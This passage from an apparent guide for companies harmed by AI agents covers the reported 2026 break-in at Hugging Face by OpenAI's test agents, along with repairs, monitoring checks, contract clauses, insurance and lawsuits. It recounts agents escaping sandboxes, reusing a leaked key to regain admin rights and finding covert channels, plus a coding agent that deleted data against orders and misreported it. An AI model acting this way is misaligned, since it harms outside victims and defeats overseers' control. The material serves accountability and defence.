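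OpenAI made a real concession by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, but the models that had refused the work were Anthropic's, and OpenAI's programme can't change what another company's filters allow. A security team should apply now for such access from each provider whose models it might need, because an application made during a break-in may not be approved until the break-in is over.

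The case for wider access is that filters can hurt defenders more than attackers. Filters can refuse defenders who use a commercial model honestly, while attackers can run an open-weight model with no usage policy or look for a way around the commercial model's restrictions. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found "universal jailbreaks" for GPT-5.6, methods that defeat a model's restrictions across many kinds of request.

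A filter that some attackers can defeat still slows the others down and exposes them to detection. Each new member of a trusted access scheme adds an account that attackers could steal, and a criminal can set up a convincing security consultancy to gain access. Hugging Face is a good candidate because it has a known security team and a documented emergency, but a provider can't check a thousand applicants as easily.

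After an incident, providers could give named staff at the affected company a few weeks' access to a restricted model instead of full membership. The model would read and explain attack logs but would have no tools and couldn't connect to anything. Somebody might still misuse its explanations, but it couldn't carry out an attack by itself. The provider should let the company keep sensitive logs on its own systems where possible, or promise not to store them.

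Delangue objects to the proposed federal shutdown power because controls on releases would have missed an unreleased model. That is true of release controls, but a law could also let the government halt a model inside a laboratory. A stronger objection is that an official would have had no occasion to use the power in July. Before its alarm went off, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, and it stopped the test itself the same day.

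The power would be more useful against a provider that refused to stop, or restarted before it had made repairs. It could also do harm if an official used it to shut down a model that hospitals or security teams depended on. A law could reduce that danger by limiting the first order to a few days and to the model and activity involved, and by requiring a judge to decide on any extension. President Trump has shown little interest in restraining providers. Condon quotes him as saying in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

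Hugging Face needed OpenAI's test agents kept off the internet and its own investigators allowed to use a good model, and these demands are compatible.

### A repair that failed in two days

OpenAI's first repair in July is a good reason to check repairs. The rebuilt package-storage program blocked the route that agents had used to gain administrator rights, and three early attempts to reach outside websites failed. But agents got out again through a different flaw less than 47 hours after the program went back online.

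The repair closed the hole that OpenAI knew about. But it was meant to keep agents off the internet, so it should have been judged by whether an agent that kept trying could still get online by any route. Jake Williams, quoted in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) by the security research firm IANS, called it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI had not added monitoring to catch later attacks on a program it knew the agents were targeting. IANS advises companies to decide in advance which agent behaviour counts as an incident, and to investigate before restoring access.

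OpenAI did better in October. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training into an offline environment and had its strongest models attack the boundaries, a practice known as red-teaming. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. It is much better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses than for another outside company to discover them, as Hugging Face did, but OpenAI built the defences, ran the attacks and decided when the results were good enough.

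### Turning OpenAI's promises into checks

OpenAI's technical report lists its repairs under the repeated label "Changes made", but some were unfinished. For example, OpenAI said it "is developing" tools to halt evaluations across the company and was still "working on" a way to end a run automatically when nobody answers an alert. A company should ask for a completion date for each item, then a test of it.

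OpenAI's goal of sending an alert within 30 minutes counts only from when its monitors flag something, so OpenAI could still meet the goal if a monitor took six hours to notice an agent. For a victim, the delay that matters starts with the agent's first forbidden act. Measured from that act, the alert in the September incident came within 15 minutes, which was a success, but one success doesn't show how many incidents the monitors miss.

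Under the second goal, responders "are expected to pause the activity" if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Nolan describes this as an automatic pause, but in August it still depended on people. The difference matters because on June 27 people had looked at a real warning and decided that the run could continue.

The table below suggests how a company writing to OpenAI in December 2026 could have each promise checked. The dates are proposals and do not come from OpenAI.

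| Promise | Test | Date | Evidence | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert within 30 minutes | Stage ten harmless escape attempts without warning the monitoring team | January 15, 2027, then every quarter | Times of each attempt and alert, including any missed | An outside evaluator such as METR |
| Pause if staff can't rule out a real problem in 30 minutes | Repeat the exercise when the first responder doesn't answer | January 15, 2027, then every quarter | Time each run stopped, and who or what stopped it | The same evaluator |
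| No internet access for high-risk work | Have strong agents try to reach a server that the examiner controls | January 31, 2027, and before each major training run | The server's log and OpenAI's network log | The examiner who runs the server |
| Research model locked away | Search for every copy and derived model, and try to open one from an ordinary researcher's account | January 31, 2027 | List of copies and record of attempts to open them | An outside auditor |
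| Clear authority to stop and restart runs | Ask on-call staff who decides, and compare their answers with the written rule | January 31, 2027 | The rule and the approval for the latest restart | The board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI |
| Software flaws reported and fixed | Repeat the original attack on the corrected version | Within a week of each fix | The developer's notice and the test result | The software's developer |

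OpenAI will not let every injured company into its research network to run these tests, but it could commission one set from an examiner and give the results to all of them. A large customer might insist on sending its own expert, while an affected third party may have to accept a signed summary from the examiner.

The checks need repeating because both the models and the provider's incentives change. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, so a company in a hurry may be tempted to cut it. OpenAI requires the monitoring for training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That threshold is sensible for hacking, but it might miss an incident like the false police tip, which came from one of Anthropic's smaller models.

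Preparing material for an outside reviewer can reveal problems that a provider's own search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search missed a set of transcripts, which it noticed in August while preparing material for METR. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then ran a much wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a preliminary scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. A provider that says it has found every incident should also state the date and scope of its search.

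### Reporting flaws to JFrog

Some repairs are outside the provider's control. OpenAI could remove JFrog's program from its research network, but only JFrog could fix it for its other users. OpenAI reported the first flaw on July 6, before the agents reached Hugging Face, and reported others after discovering the intrusion. It also helped JFrog reproduce the problems and confirm that the fixes worked.

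JFrog is a good source for this part of the plan because it knows when each report arrived and has its own customers to protect. A harmed company that uses the program should ask JFrog which versions contain the flaws, install a corrected version, and have someone confirm that the old attack no longer works.

Correcting a program may not remove an intruder's access. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the program's storage and used it to make themselves administrators again. The company should therefore replace every key the program held and look for accounts nobody recognises, and OpenAI should do the same before it describes the repair as complete.

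OpenAI disclosed another flaw in widely used software when it resumed training in October. As agents find more of these flaws, developers will need time to fix them, and a provider that publishes the details too early could help attackers exploit them. The provider can still give the developer all the details privately on the first day and tell the public that a fix is coming.

### A suspension clause

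The clause below is for a contract between a model provider and a business customer. It lets the customer stop the agent before settling any dispute with the provider, and requires the provider to prove that its repair works before the agent returns to service.

> **Suspension and return to service.** (1) If the Customer reasonably suspects an agent security incident involving the Provider's models, it may immediately suspend all or part of its use by written notice, and owes no usage fees or minimum payments for the suspended part during the suspension. (2) Within one hour of receiving notice that one of its own agents is in the Customer's systems, the Provider shall stop that agent and every related run, and cancel any credentials the Provider controls that the agent could use. It shall preserve the records before deleting anything, unless this would delay the stop. (3) The Provider may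 suspend a Customer's agent that is harming others. It shall limit the suspension to that agent where it safely can, give its reasons within 24 hours, and let the Customer retrieve its data and logs. (4) Suspended access to the Customer's systems shall resume only when the Provider has identified the cause or explained what remains unknown, a test agreed with the Customer has shown that the repair works, and a named person at the Customer has approved the return in writing. (5) During a suspension, the Provider shall offer an unaffected model at no higher price, if it has one, and reasonable help in moving the work elsewhere. (6) If the Provider has not met the conditions in (4) within 30 days, the Customer may end the agreement without penalty and recover fees paid in advance for the unused period.

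Providers will object most to paragraph 1, because a customer that regrets a large commitment could invent a suspicion to avoid paying. To prevent this, the parties can require the customer to give a short written reason, and let the provider charge for the suspension period if an independent examiner later finds that the customer had no reasonable basis. The customer should not accept a term that requires it to prove the incident before suspending, since the proof may be in the provider's logs.

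Providers will also resist the one-hour limit in paragraph 2. OpenAI took more than five hours on July 19, but its current goals are 30 minutes for an alert and 30 more for a decision, so it would have difficulty calling the limit unrealistic. A smaller provider without staff on duty at night might negotiate a four-hour limit, and the customer can cancel its own keys in the meantime.

An affected third party has no contract that could include any of this. It can send the provider paragraphs 2 and 4 as a request and keep the agent blocked until the provider answers.

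## Compensation under contract, by negotiation and from insurance

Repairing an agent does not compensate the company for its losses. The company can claim under its contract, negotiate a payment or turn to its insurer, and in each case it will have to say how much it lost.

### Counting the losses

| Loss | What to count | Evidence, and the usual dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Forensic firms, lawyers, extra log storage | Invoices. The other side may say the work went beyond the incident |
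| Replacing credentials | New keys and tokens, rebuilt machines | Work tickets. Some of the work may have been overdue anyway |
| Restoring data | Recovery services, re-entering records by hand | Invoices and timesheets. Better backups might have avoided the cost |
| Downtime | Profit on lost sales, plus costs that continued | Sales in comparable weeks. Some customers only postponed their orders |
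| Customer claims | Refunds, settlements, the cost of notifying people | Contracts and correspondence. Voluntary refunds are harder to recover |
| Staff time | Overtime, temporary workers, hours taken from other jobs | Timesheets. The company would have paid its salaried staff anyway |

A company claiming losses from an incident has to subtract any money the incident saved it. When Delta Air Lines calculated the cost of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, it added $380 million of lost revenue to $170 million of extra expenses, then subtracted about $50 million saved on fuel. Leaving out such savings gives the other side an easy reason to distrust the rest of the claim.

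### The providers' standard terms

A paying customer accepts limits on its claim when it signs up. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement caps the company's total liability at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event and excludes indirect losses, including lost profits. Both limits remain in the current agreement, dated January 1, 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

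ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the current exceptions to the cap, which are gross negligence (carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake), wilful misconduct, indemnities and the customer's unpaid bills. The May 2025 version also let a customer claim indirect losses if OpenAI broke its security commitments, but the cap still applied to the total.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain the same twelve-month cap but exclude more kinds of loss, including lost revenue and lost data as well as lost profits. Only indemnities are exempt from the limits. The limits apply to negligence, so a customer can't avoid them by claiming carelessness instead of breach of contract. California law, which governs the terms for customers outside Europe, doesn't let a company use such limits to avoid responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury.

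Google's liability terms depend on the product. The *Gemini Enterprise* terms for the Business Edition set no cap and rely on Google's general terms of service. The May 2024 version of those general terms capped Google's liability to business users at the greater of $500 or 125% of twelve months' fees, and excluded lost profits.

All three companies also make the customer responsible for what an agent does. Google's clause makes the customer "solely responsible" for configuring and supervising its agents and "for all actions they perform". Anthropic's terms make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, cover its "dots" and other agent features and tell users, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." ConductAtlas (2026) dates that clause to September 30, about ten weeks after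 OpenAI admitted that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

There is a decent case for such clauses, because the customer chooses which keys the agent gets and a provider can't know that one of them gives access to a live database. But the clauses don't distinguish between an agent that follows a foolish instruction and one that ignores a sensible one. OpenAI's phrase "on your behalf" gives a customer some room to argue that an agent that did what it was told not to do was no longer acting for the customer, while Google's "all actions" leaves much less room for that argument.

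| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, Gemini Enterprise Business Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Twelve months' payments | Twelve months' fees | Set by Google's general terms |
| Lost profits | Excluded, with exceptions | Excluded | Excluded in the 2024 general terms |
| Gross negligence | Outside the cap | No exception stated | No exception in the product terms |
| Agents' actions | User responsible | Customer responsible for all account activity | Customer solely responsible |
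| Trial features | No liability | $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less | No separate rule in the product terms |

The last row matters because companies often release new agent features as previews. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer that uses a preview feature on live data can recover at most $1,000, no matter how much it normally spends.

### Why a copyright indemnity does not help

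Providers do advertise one generous promise, to protect customers from intellectual property claims over what the models produce. By the end of 2023, Anthropic had joined Microsoft, Adobe, OpenAI, Google and others in offering this protection, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Customers were afraid of being sued if a model reproduced somebody's book or photograph.

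This indemnity pays when an outsider sues the customer for infringement. If an agent wipes the customer's database, the indemnity doesn't cover the loss, because no outsider has sued for infringement. It also doesn't cover a suit by the customer's own clients over their lost records, because that isn't an infringement claim.

An agent that copied another company's private source code into its output might give rise to the kind of claim that providers' indemnities cover, but the exclusions would still be an obstacle. Anthropic's indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from combining its service with other technology, and an agent is a model combined with tools. Google limits its additional AI indemnity to a list of named services.

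Customers also indemnify providers. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required customers to cover it, without a cap, against third-party claims related to the applications they had built on its models. A deployer whose agent damaged a third party's systems could therefore have to pay that party's claim against OpenAI as well as the claim against itself. Anthropic's equivalent is narrower, covering claims related to the customer's inputs and to uses that break Anthropic's rules.

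### A worked example

Bexley Freight is an invented company that runs a scheduling agent on a provider's model. It has paid the provider $360,000 in fees over twelve months. The agent corrupts Bexley's live schedule, and the company loses $914,000: $140,000 in forensics, $54,000 in staff time and $720,000 in lost business.

Under standard terms the calculation has two steps:

1. Remove the excluded losses. Treating all the lost business as lost profit, $914,000 − $720,000 = $194,000.
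2. Compare the result with the cap. Since $194,000 is less than $360,000, the cap has no effect.

Bexley could recover at most $194,000, about 21% of its loss. It would first have to show that the provider broke a promise, which is difficult when the provider supplies the service "as is", though OpenAI does promise that its services will broadly match their documentation. The provider might also argue that forensics are an "incidental" cost, or that Bexley would have paid its staff anyway.

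Different facts change the ceiling a great deal:

| Situation | Most Bexley could recover |
|---|---|
| Standard terms | $194,000 |
| OpenAI broke its security commitments (May 2025 terms) | $360,000 |
| OpenAI was grossly negligent | $914,000 |
| The agent ran on an Anthropic preview feature | $1,000 |
| The agent ran on an OpenAI preview feature | Nothing |

Customers tend to bargain over the cap, but raising the cap alone would not help Bexley. With a cap of three times its fees, or $1,080,000, it would still recover $194,000, because the exclusion removes most of its loss before the cap applies. If it kept the ordinary cap and removed the exclusion, it would recover $360,000. It would need both changes to recover its full loss.

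A large customer could ask for a separate, higher cap for agent security incidents and a definition such as "Direct losses include the reasonable cost of investigation, replacing credentials, restoring data, notifying customers and staff time, and profits lost in the first 30 days." The provider will want a higher price, and may reasonably insist that the customer keep backups and restrict the agent's permissions. A customer that pays $100 a month has little hope of negotiating any of this, so its cap stays at $1,200 even if it loses as much as Bexley.

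### The same loss without a contract

Suppose the provider's own test agent had instead caused the same $914,000 loss at Larkfield Parts, the invented seller of tractor parts, which has no contract with the provider. Larkfield never agreed to a cap or to give up claims for lost profits, so it can claim the whole amount. But it also has no contractual promise to rely on, so it would have to sue, perhaps for negligence or under anti-hacking law. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that the prospects for holding companies accountable are unclear.

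Larkfield's position is riskier than Bexley's but not clearly worse. A 22% chance of recovering $914,000 is worth about $201,000 before legal costs, slightly more than Bexley would get if it won. Larkfield can also sue in open court, while OpenAI and Anthropic both send customers' disputes to private arbitration. A provider that wants to avoid a public judgment therefore has more reason to settle with Larkfield.

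Many companies harmed by a provider's test will also have an account with that provider, and its lawyers will probably cite the account's terms. Anthropic's cap applies to damages "arising out of or related to" those terms, which doesn't seem to include damages from a break-in during an unrelated test. The company should still have a lawyer check before it agrees to any new terms, because OpenAI's agreement requires arbitration even of disputes that arose before the customer signed.

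### What injured customers have received

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, even though he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", offered Lemkin a refund and promised a review. Replit did not announce the size of the refund, but it was probably small, since Lemkin had reported $607.70 in extra charges after a few days of use, on top of a $25 monthly plan. Replit also began separating customers' test databases from their live ones, which was worth more than the refund because it protected every other customer too. Replit was the deployer, and the firms whose models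 it used took no part in the response.

The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 cost more and led to no known payment. The companies agree on the basic facts but not on who was at fault. PocketOS's founder blamed Cursor's agent and Railway's design, while Railway's chief executive pointed to the agent's access key. No court has ruled on who was at fault.

PocketOS got its data back, which was the remedy it needed most. Claiming money would have been difficult. PocketOS used Anthropic's model through Cursor's product, so it may have had no contract with Anthropic, and its contracts with Cursor and Railway would have limited any claim against them. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) opens with this incident because it is hard to tell whose policy should cover it.

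The best precedent for a large claim is the CrowdStrike outage, which involved no AI agent. On July 19, 2024, the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It then sent $10 Uber Eats gift cards to staff and partners who had been helping customers. Uber flagged so many of the cards as suspicious that some stopped working. The press unfairly treated the cards as CrowdStrike's compensation for the outage, but such a small gift was bound to seem insulting when losses ran to billions of dollars.

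CrowdStrike compensated customers mainly by giving them additional security modules for free, along with more flexible contracts. It expected this to reduce its subscription revenue by about $30 million in each of the next two quarters. The approach worked well for CrowdStrike, which kept around 97% of its subscription business.

Delta, which had cancelled about 7,000 flights, sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024 to recover $500 million in losses. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped liability "in the single-digit millions", no more than about 2% of the claim. Delta therefore alleged gross negligence, arguing that CrowdStrike had not tested the update on even one computer. It also alleged computer trespass, saying it had never agreed to receive such an update. In May 2025 the judge let both claims proceed.

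That ruling only allowed Delta to try to prove its case and did not find that CrowdStrike owes anything. A company that wants to cite the lawsuit should first check its current status. The ruling still shows how a customer can get past the first attempt to dismiss a claim far above the cap. OpenAI's customer contract includes the gross-negligence exception. To use it, a customer will need evidence that staff saw warnings and ignored them, so the provider's alert records can help the customer recover money as well as understand the incident.

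### Payment in kind

Providers would usually rather offer free services than pay cash. Either can set expectations for later incidents, and TechSpot (2026) saw this risk even in Hugging Face's request for computing power. But a provider can present free services as support.

The victim should value an offer of credits at the cash it would save. Suppose the provider offers Bexley $500,000 of credits that expire after a year. They would save Bexley the $360,000 it already spends on the service each year. The other $140,000 is worth something only if Bexley has a use for extra computing. The same credits would be worth almost nothing to Larkfield, which uses no AI models. If Larkfield did find a use for all of them, they would cost a provider with a 70% margin about $150,000, and the provider would gain a customer.

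Credits also give customers a reason to stay with the provider that harmed them. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), customers redeem credits for OpenAI's own services. A customer that was considering leaving might stay until it has used its credits, and by then it may have built more of its work on the same models.

Accepting free credits may also reduce what a customer can later claim, because OpenAI and Anthropic both calculate their liability caps from what the customer has paid. If Bexley uses only free credits for a year, a plain reading of the terms would put the cap at zero for an incident at the end of that year. A company that accepts credits should get the provider to agree in writing that they count as fees paid.

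Other kinds of help are easier to recommend. Providers can offer computing power that lets the victim run any company's models. Temporary access to a strong security model can be valuable in the first few days. If it reduced a $140,000 forensic bill by a quarter, it would save $35,000, but the same access six months later would save nothing. Engineers who know how the agent behaved may be even more useful, although Delta's chief executive was unimpressed when CrowdStrike offered his airline free consulting advice.

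A reasonable counter-offer is cash for the costs the company has already paid, plus services for future protection. The company should also read any terms it has to accept, because activating free access may mean agreeing to the provider's standard terms, including arbitration. The provider may also want a release, which is a promise to bring no further claims. The company should not sign one until investigators have established what the agent took.

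### What large companies say about who should pay

Executives at the Reuters NEXT conference in New York in December 2026 disagreed about who should be responsible for AI cyberattacks. The chief executive of the food company Kraft Heinz said that the people who create AI models should bear more of the responsibility, and that technology companies could not be left to regulate themselves. But he was unsure who should ultimately pay for an attack, the Chinese financial site CFi.CN reported in *AI网络攻击激增 企业高管质疑科技巨头责任归属* (2026).

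The chief executive of UPS placed more of the responsibility on companies like her own. UPS holds 70 petabytes of data, and she said it must answer for that data if something goes wrong. She also wanted AI laboratories to share responsibility for the cost of security, with the details depending on the case. She said that taking seven days to fix a software flaw was once acceptable but is now far too long.

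In Ukraine, InternetUA's *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026) reports that a Google representative compared the question of who should pay for damage from AI attacks to whether computer makers should answer for crimes committed with their machines. The comparison is only partly convincing when a criminal misuses a model, because a provider runs the model on its own servers and can watch for abuse, whereas a computer maker can't see how its machines are used after they are sold. It does not apply when the provider's own test agent causes the damage.

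The discussion arose from a case in which one hacker used about $5,000 of commercial AI credits to break into more than 100 companies' websites, or roughly $50 per break-in, according to CFi.CN's *AI黑客攻击成本仅50美元 企业损失到底谁来赔* (2026). Investigating and recovering from each break-in usually costs far more. Even if the police catch the attacker, there will rarely be enough money to compensate the victims, so they will look to the provider or their insurers.

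### What cyber insurance covers

A typical cyber policy pays for investigators, lawyers, restoring data and notifying customers. It also covers profits lost during an interruption, usually after a waiting period of several hours, and claims others bring against the insured company. The company itself pays an initial amount, called the retention. CFi.CN puts worldwide cyber premiums at nearly $15 billion in 2025 and cites a forecast of $28 billion by 2030.

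A cyber insurance policy should cover a break-in by an outside AI agent fairly well. Cover under most policies depends on unauthorised access, and whether the intruder was a person makes little difference to the victim's claim. Cover is less certain when a company's own agent deletes data using a valid key. Because nobody has broken in, the company needs cover for "system failure" or operational error, which some policies leave out or limit to a smaller sum.

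Supplier outages are another weak point. If a provider shuts down a model for safety reasons and a customer's business stops, the customer needs contingent business interruption cover, which applies when another company's system fails. In *AI cyber liability risk is outpacing the coverage you think you have* (Rosanes, 2026), Ed Chadwick, a broker at Jencap, warns of gaps in cover for cloud outages. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), David Halbreich, a lawyer at Reed Smith, discusses supplier outages and models that fail gradually. Gradual failures fit badly with policies written for events with a specific date.

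The CrowdStrike outage gives an idea of how much loss insurance can leave uncovered. Parametrix, a company that models cloud risk, estimated that the outage cost the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that cyber insurance would cover no more than 10% to 20% of that.

### AI exclusions and policies for agents

Insurers began excluding AI from some policies in 2025. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes, which removes cover for claims linked to almost any use of AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the industry, released optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability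 policies from January 2026.

These changes matter less to a company that an agent has broken into than to a company that deploys one. General liability policies mostly cover injuries and physical damage, and many already excluded lost data. But if a deployer's agent harms a client, the deployer would rely on its professional liability policy, and Berkley wrote its exclusion for that kind of policy.

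Other insurers saw a market for AI cover. In 2025 Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling policies that cover losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded the same year, combines insurance for agents with a security standard and regular audits. An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a good reason to test the agent, perhaps a better one than the company selling it. But these policies are new, and there is little public evidence yet of how insurers handle large claims under them.

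Before renewing a policy, a company should question its insurer in writing, because a broker's reassurance over the phone will be of little use later. It should ask whether the policy covers damage by the company's own agent using valid credentials, and whether it covers damage by a stranger's agent. It should also ask whether any exclusion mentions AI and, if so, whether that exclusion applies to an attacker's AI as well as the company's.

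### The insurer's claim against the provider

An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over its client's right to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, which is called subrogation. InternetUA and CFi.CN report that insurers may use subrogation against AI developers. The insurer gets only the rights its client had, so the cap and exclusions in a customer's contract bind the insurer too.

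Suppose Bexley's insurance policy has a $50,000 retention, pays up to $500,000 for lost business and doesn't cover ordinary staff time. Suppose also that the provider accepts that it owes the full $194,000, and that the insurer lets Bexley recover its retention first.

| Loss | Amount | Insurer pays | Provider pays Bexley | Bexley bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics | $140,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
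| Staff time | $54,000 | $0 | $54,000 | $0 |
| Lost business | $720,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $220,000 |
| Total | $914,000 | $590,000 | $104,000 | $220,000 |

The insurer could then pursue the provider for the $90,000 it spent on forensics, which would bring the provider's bill to $194,000. The insurer can't recover any of the $500,000, because Bexley gave up the right to claim lost profits when it accepted the contract. If Larkfield had held the same policy, the insurer could try to recover the full $590,000.

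For a small company, claiming on its insurance and leaving the insurer to sue may be the most realistic way to hold a provider responsible for its agent. Insurers routinely bring such cases, and an insurer that had paid several victims of the same agent could pursue all the losses together.

If a company signs a release in return for credits from the provider, it may end its insurer's right to claim against the provider, and the insurer may then refuse to pay or demand its money back. The company should tell its insurer about the incident as soon as it can and get the insurer's written consent before accepting anything from the provider.

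## Lawsuits and state investigations

If the provider won't pay and insurance doesn't cover the loss, the injured company can sue. A court can order the provider to pay damages, hand over internal records and change how it runs its agents. Such lawsuits have hardly any precedent. Constantin cites a CNBC report that a case filed on September 29, 2026 appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. An injured company has to rely mostly on laws written for human hackers, careless businesses and faulty goods.

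### Claims an injured company could bring

The table covers American law, and mostly California's, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there.

| Claim | What helps the company | What is hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Federal anti-hacking law | Covers the cost of investigating and restoring data | That the provider intended the access |
| California anti-hacking law | Covers causing access as well as gaining it, and the court may award legal fees | That the provider acted knowingly |
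| Negligence | No need to show intent or knowledge | That the loss is more than purely financial |
| Trespass to computers | The agent need not have stolen anything | That someone interfered intentionally and impaired the system |
| Product liability | No need to show carelessness | That the model was a product, and that it damaged something other than the company's finances |

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue once its losses reach $5,000 within a year. Lost revenue counts only if the intrusion interrupted service. Larkfield Parts, the invented company that lost $914,000 to a provider's test agent, could include its $140,000 forensic bill fairly easily, but it would have to show that an interruption caused its $720,000 in lost business. The Act also bars claims for negligent software design, and a provider will try to describe the incident that way.

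Both anti-hacking laws depend on someone's state of mind, which makes them hard to apply when software did the hacking. A company is normally responsible for what its employees know and do at work. But an AI agent is not an employee, nor is it an "agent" in the legal sense, which means a person who has agreed to act for someone else. One of OpenAI's agents produced text calling the plan to attack Hugging Face "clearly infrastructure hacking", but no settled rule lets a court treat that text as OpenAI's own knowledge.

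The claimant has a stronger argument if it relies on what the provider's staff knew. This was easier for Amazon in its case against Perplexity, because Perplexity's staff had designed a browser assistant to enter Amazon accounts. If an agent enters a company's systems by accident during a test, the company has to show that the provider's staff knew their agents were entering other people's systems, or deliberately avoided finding out. The company can at least strengthen any future case by writing to tell the provider that no agent has permission to enter its systems. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after receiving such a letter.

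A negligence claim avoids the problem of proving knowledge. The company suing has to show that the provider owed it a duty of care, was careless, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm. OpenAI has conceded a good deal of this by publishing the warnings its staff saw in May and June. California courts don't accept later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, so a claimant should rely on the timeline in OpenAI's technical report rather than its list of improvements.

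Negligence claims face a bigger obstacle when the loss is purely financial. In 2015 a gas storage site near Los Angeles leaked for months, and local businesses lost customers because thousands of residents had to move out. California's Supreme Court decided in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income through negligence claims, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. If an agent wipes a company's database, the company can argue that the data was property, though courts disagree about whether data counts. A company that only had to investigate a break-in and change its passwords has a weaker claim.

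Trespass to computers usually requires some harm to the machine. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court found no trespass when a former employee sent critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel staff, because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. An agent that takes over a server affects it much more than an unwelcome email does, but an agent that quietly copies files may not. The interference also has to be intentional, which again raises the question of whose intent counts.

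A strict liability claim under American product liability law wouldn't require the company to prove carelessness. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's June complaint against OpenAI includes such a claim, along with negligence and public nuisance. But that case concerns a product on sale to the public, and OpenAI never sold the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. American courts also generally don't award compensation for purely financial losses under product liability.

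### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, brought the September case in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes Whitmer as saying there were "structural reasons" for that. One reason may be that Hugging Face's new owner, Nvidia, sells AI chips to companies such as OpenAI.

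The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law by accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing others to access them, by taking or using data, and by introducing a "computer contaminant", the law's term for malicious code. But only the owner or lessee of a computer or its data can sue for damages under that law. LASST owns nothing that the agents entered, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices and lets a claimant cite a breach of another law as the unlawful practice.

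LASST argues that OpenAI acted knowingly because both the agents and people at OpenAI knew what they were doing. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the allegation that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST contends that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control.

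The evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI decided to resume the hacking tests on July 7 after its staff had seen agents misbehave and get online without permission, which is probably LASST's strongest evidence. But nothing OpenAI has published shows that anyone there knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Wilful blindness generally means suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding confirmation, whereas the decision to let a run continue on June 27 could have been just bad judgement.

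LASST can argue that OpenAI's conduct was unfair even if OpenAI did not knowingly commit a crime. In its complaint, LASST accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" and cites the August appeal in which OpenAI and other companies urged organisations to strengthen their own defences. That criticism seems reasonable, but "unfair" is a vaguer standard than "unlawful" and gives a judge more room to disagree.

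LASST also has to prove standing, meaning it has suffered an injury of its own. The Unfair Competition Law requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public, and that it has given three such briefings. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a medical association that had diverted staff time to fight an insurer's policy, but said time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. OpenAI can reply that briefing people about AI accidents is LASST's ordinary work, so the hack didn't take staff away from other projects.

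LASST wants court orders and legal fees but no damages. The main order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. OpenAI maintains that it didn't know what its agents were doing, so an order against *knowing* access might not have prevented the July intrusion. A judge could do more by requiring particular safeguards, such as offline testing. Whitmer told Lotz that an injunction would give OpenAI and the industry an incentive to change how they develop models.

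OpenAI calls Hugging Face "a serious incident" but says the lawsuit is "completely without merit".

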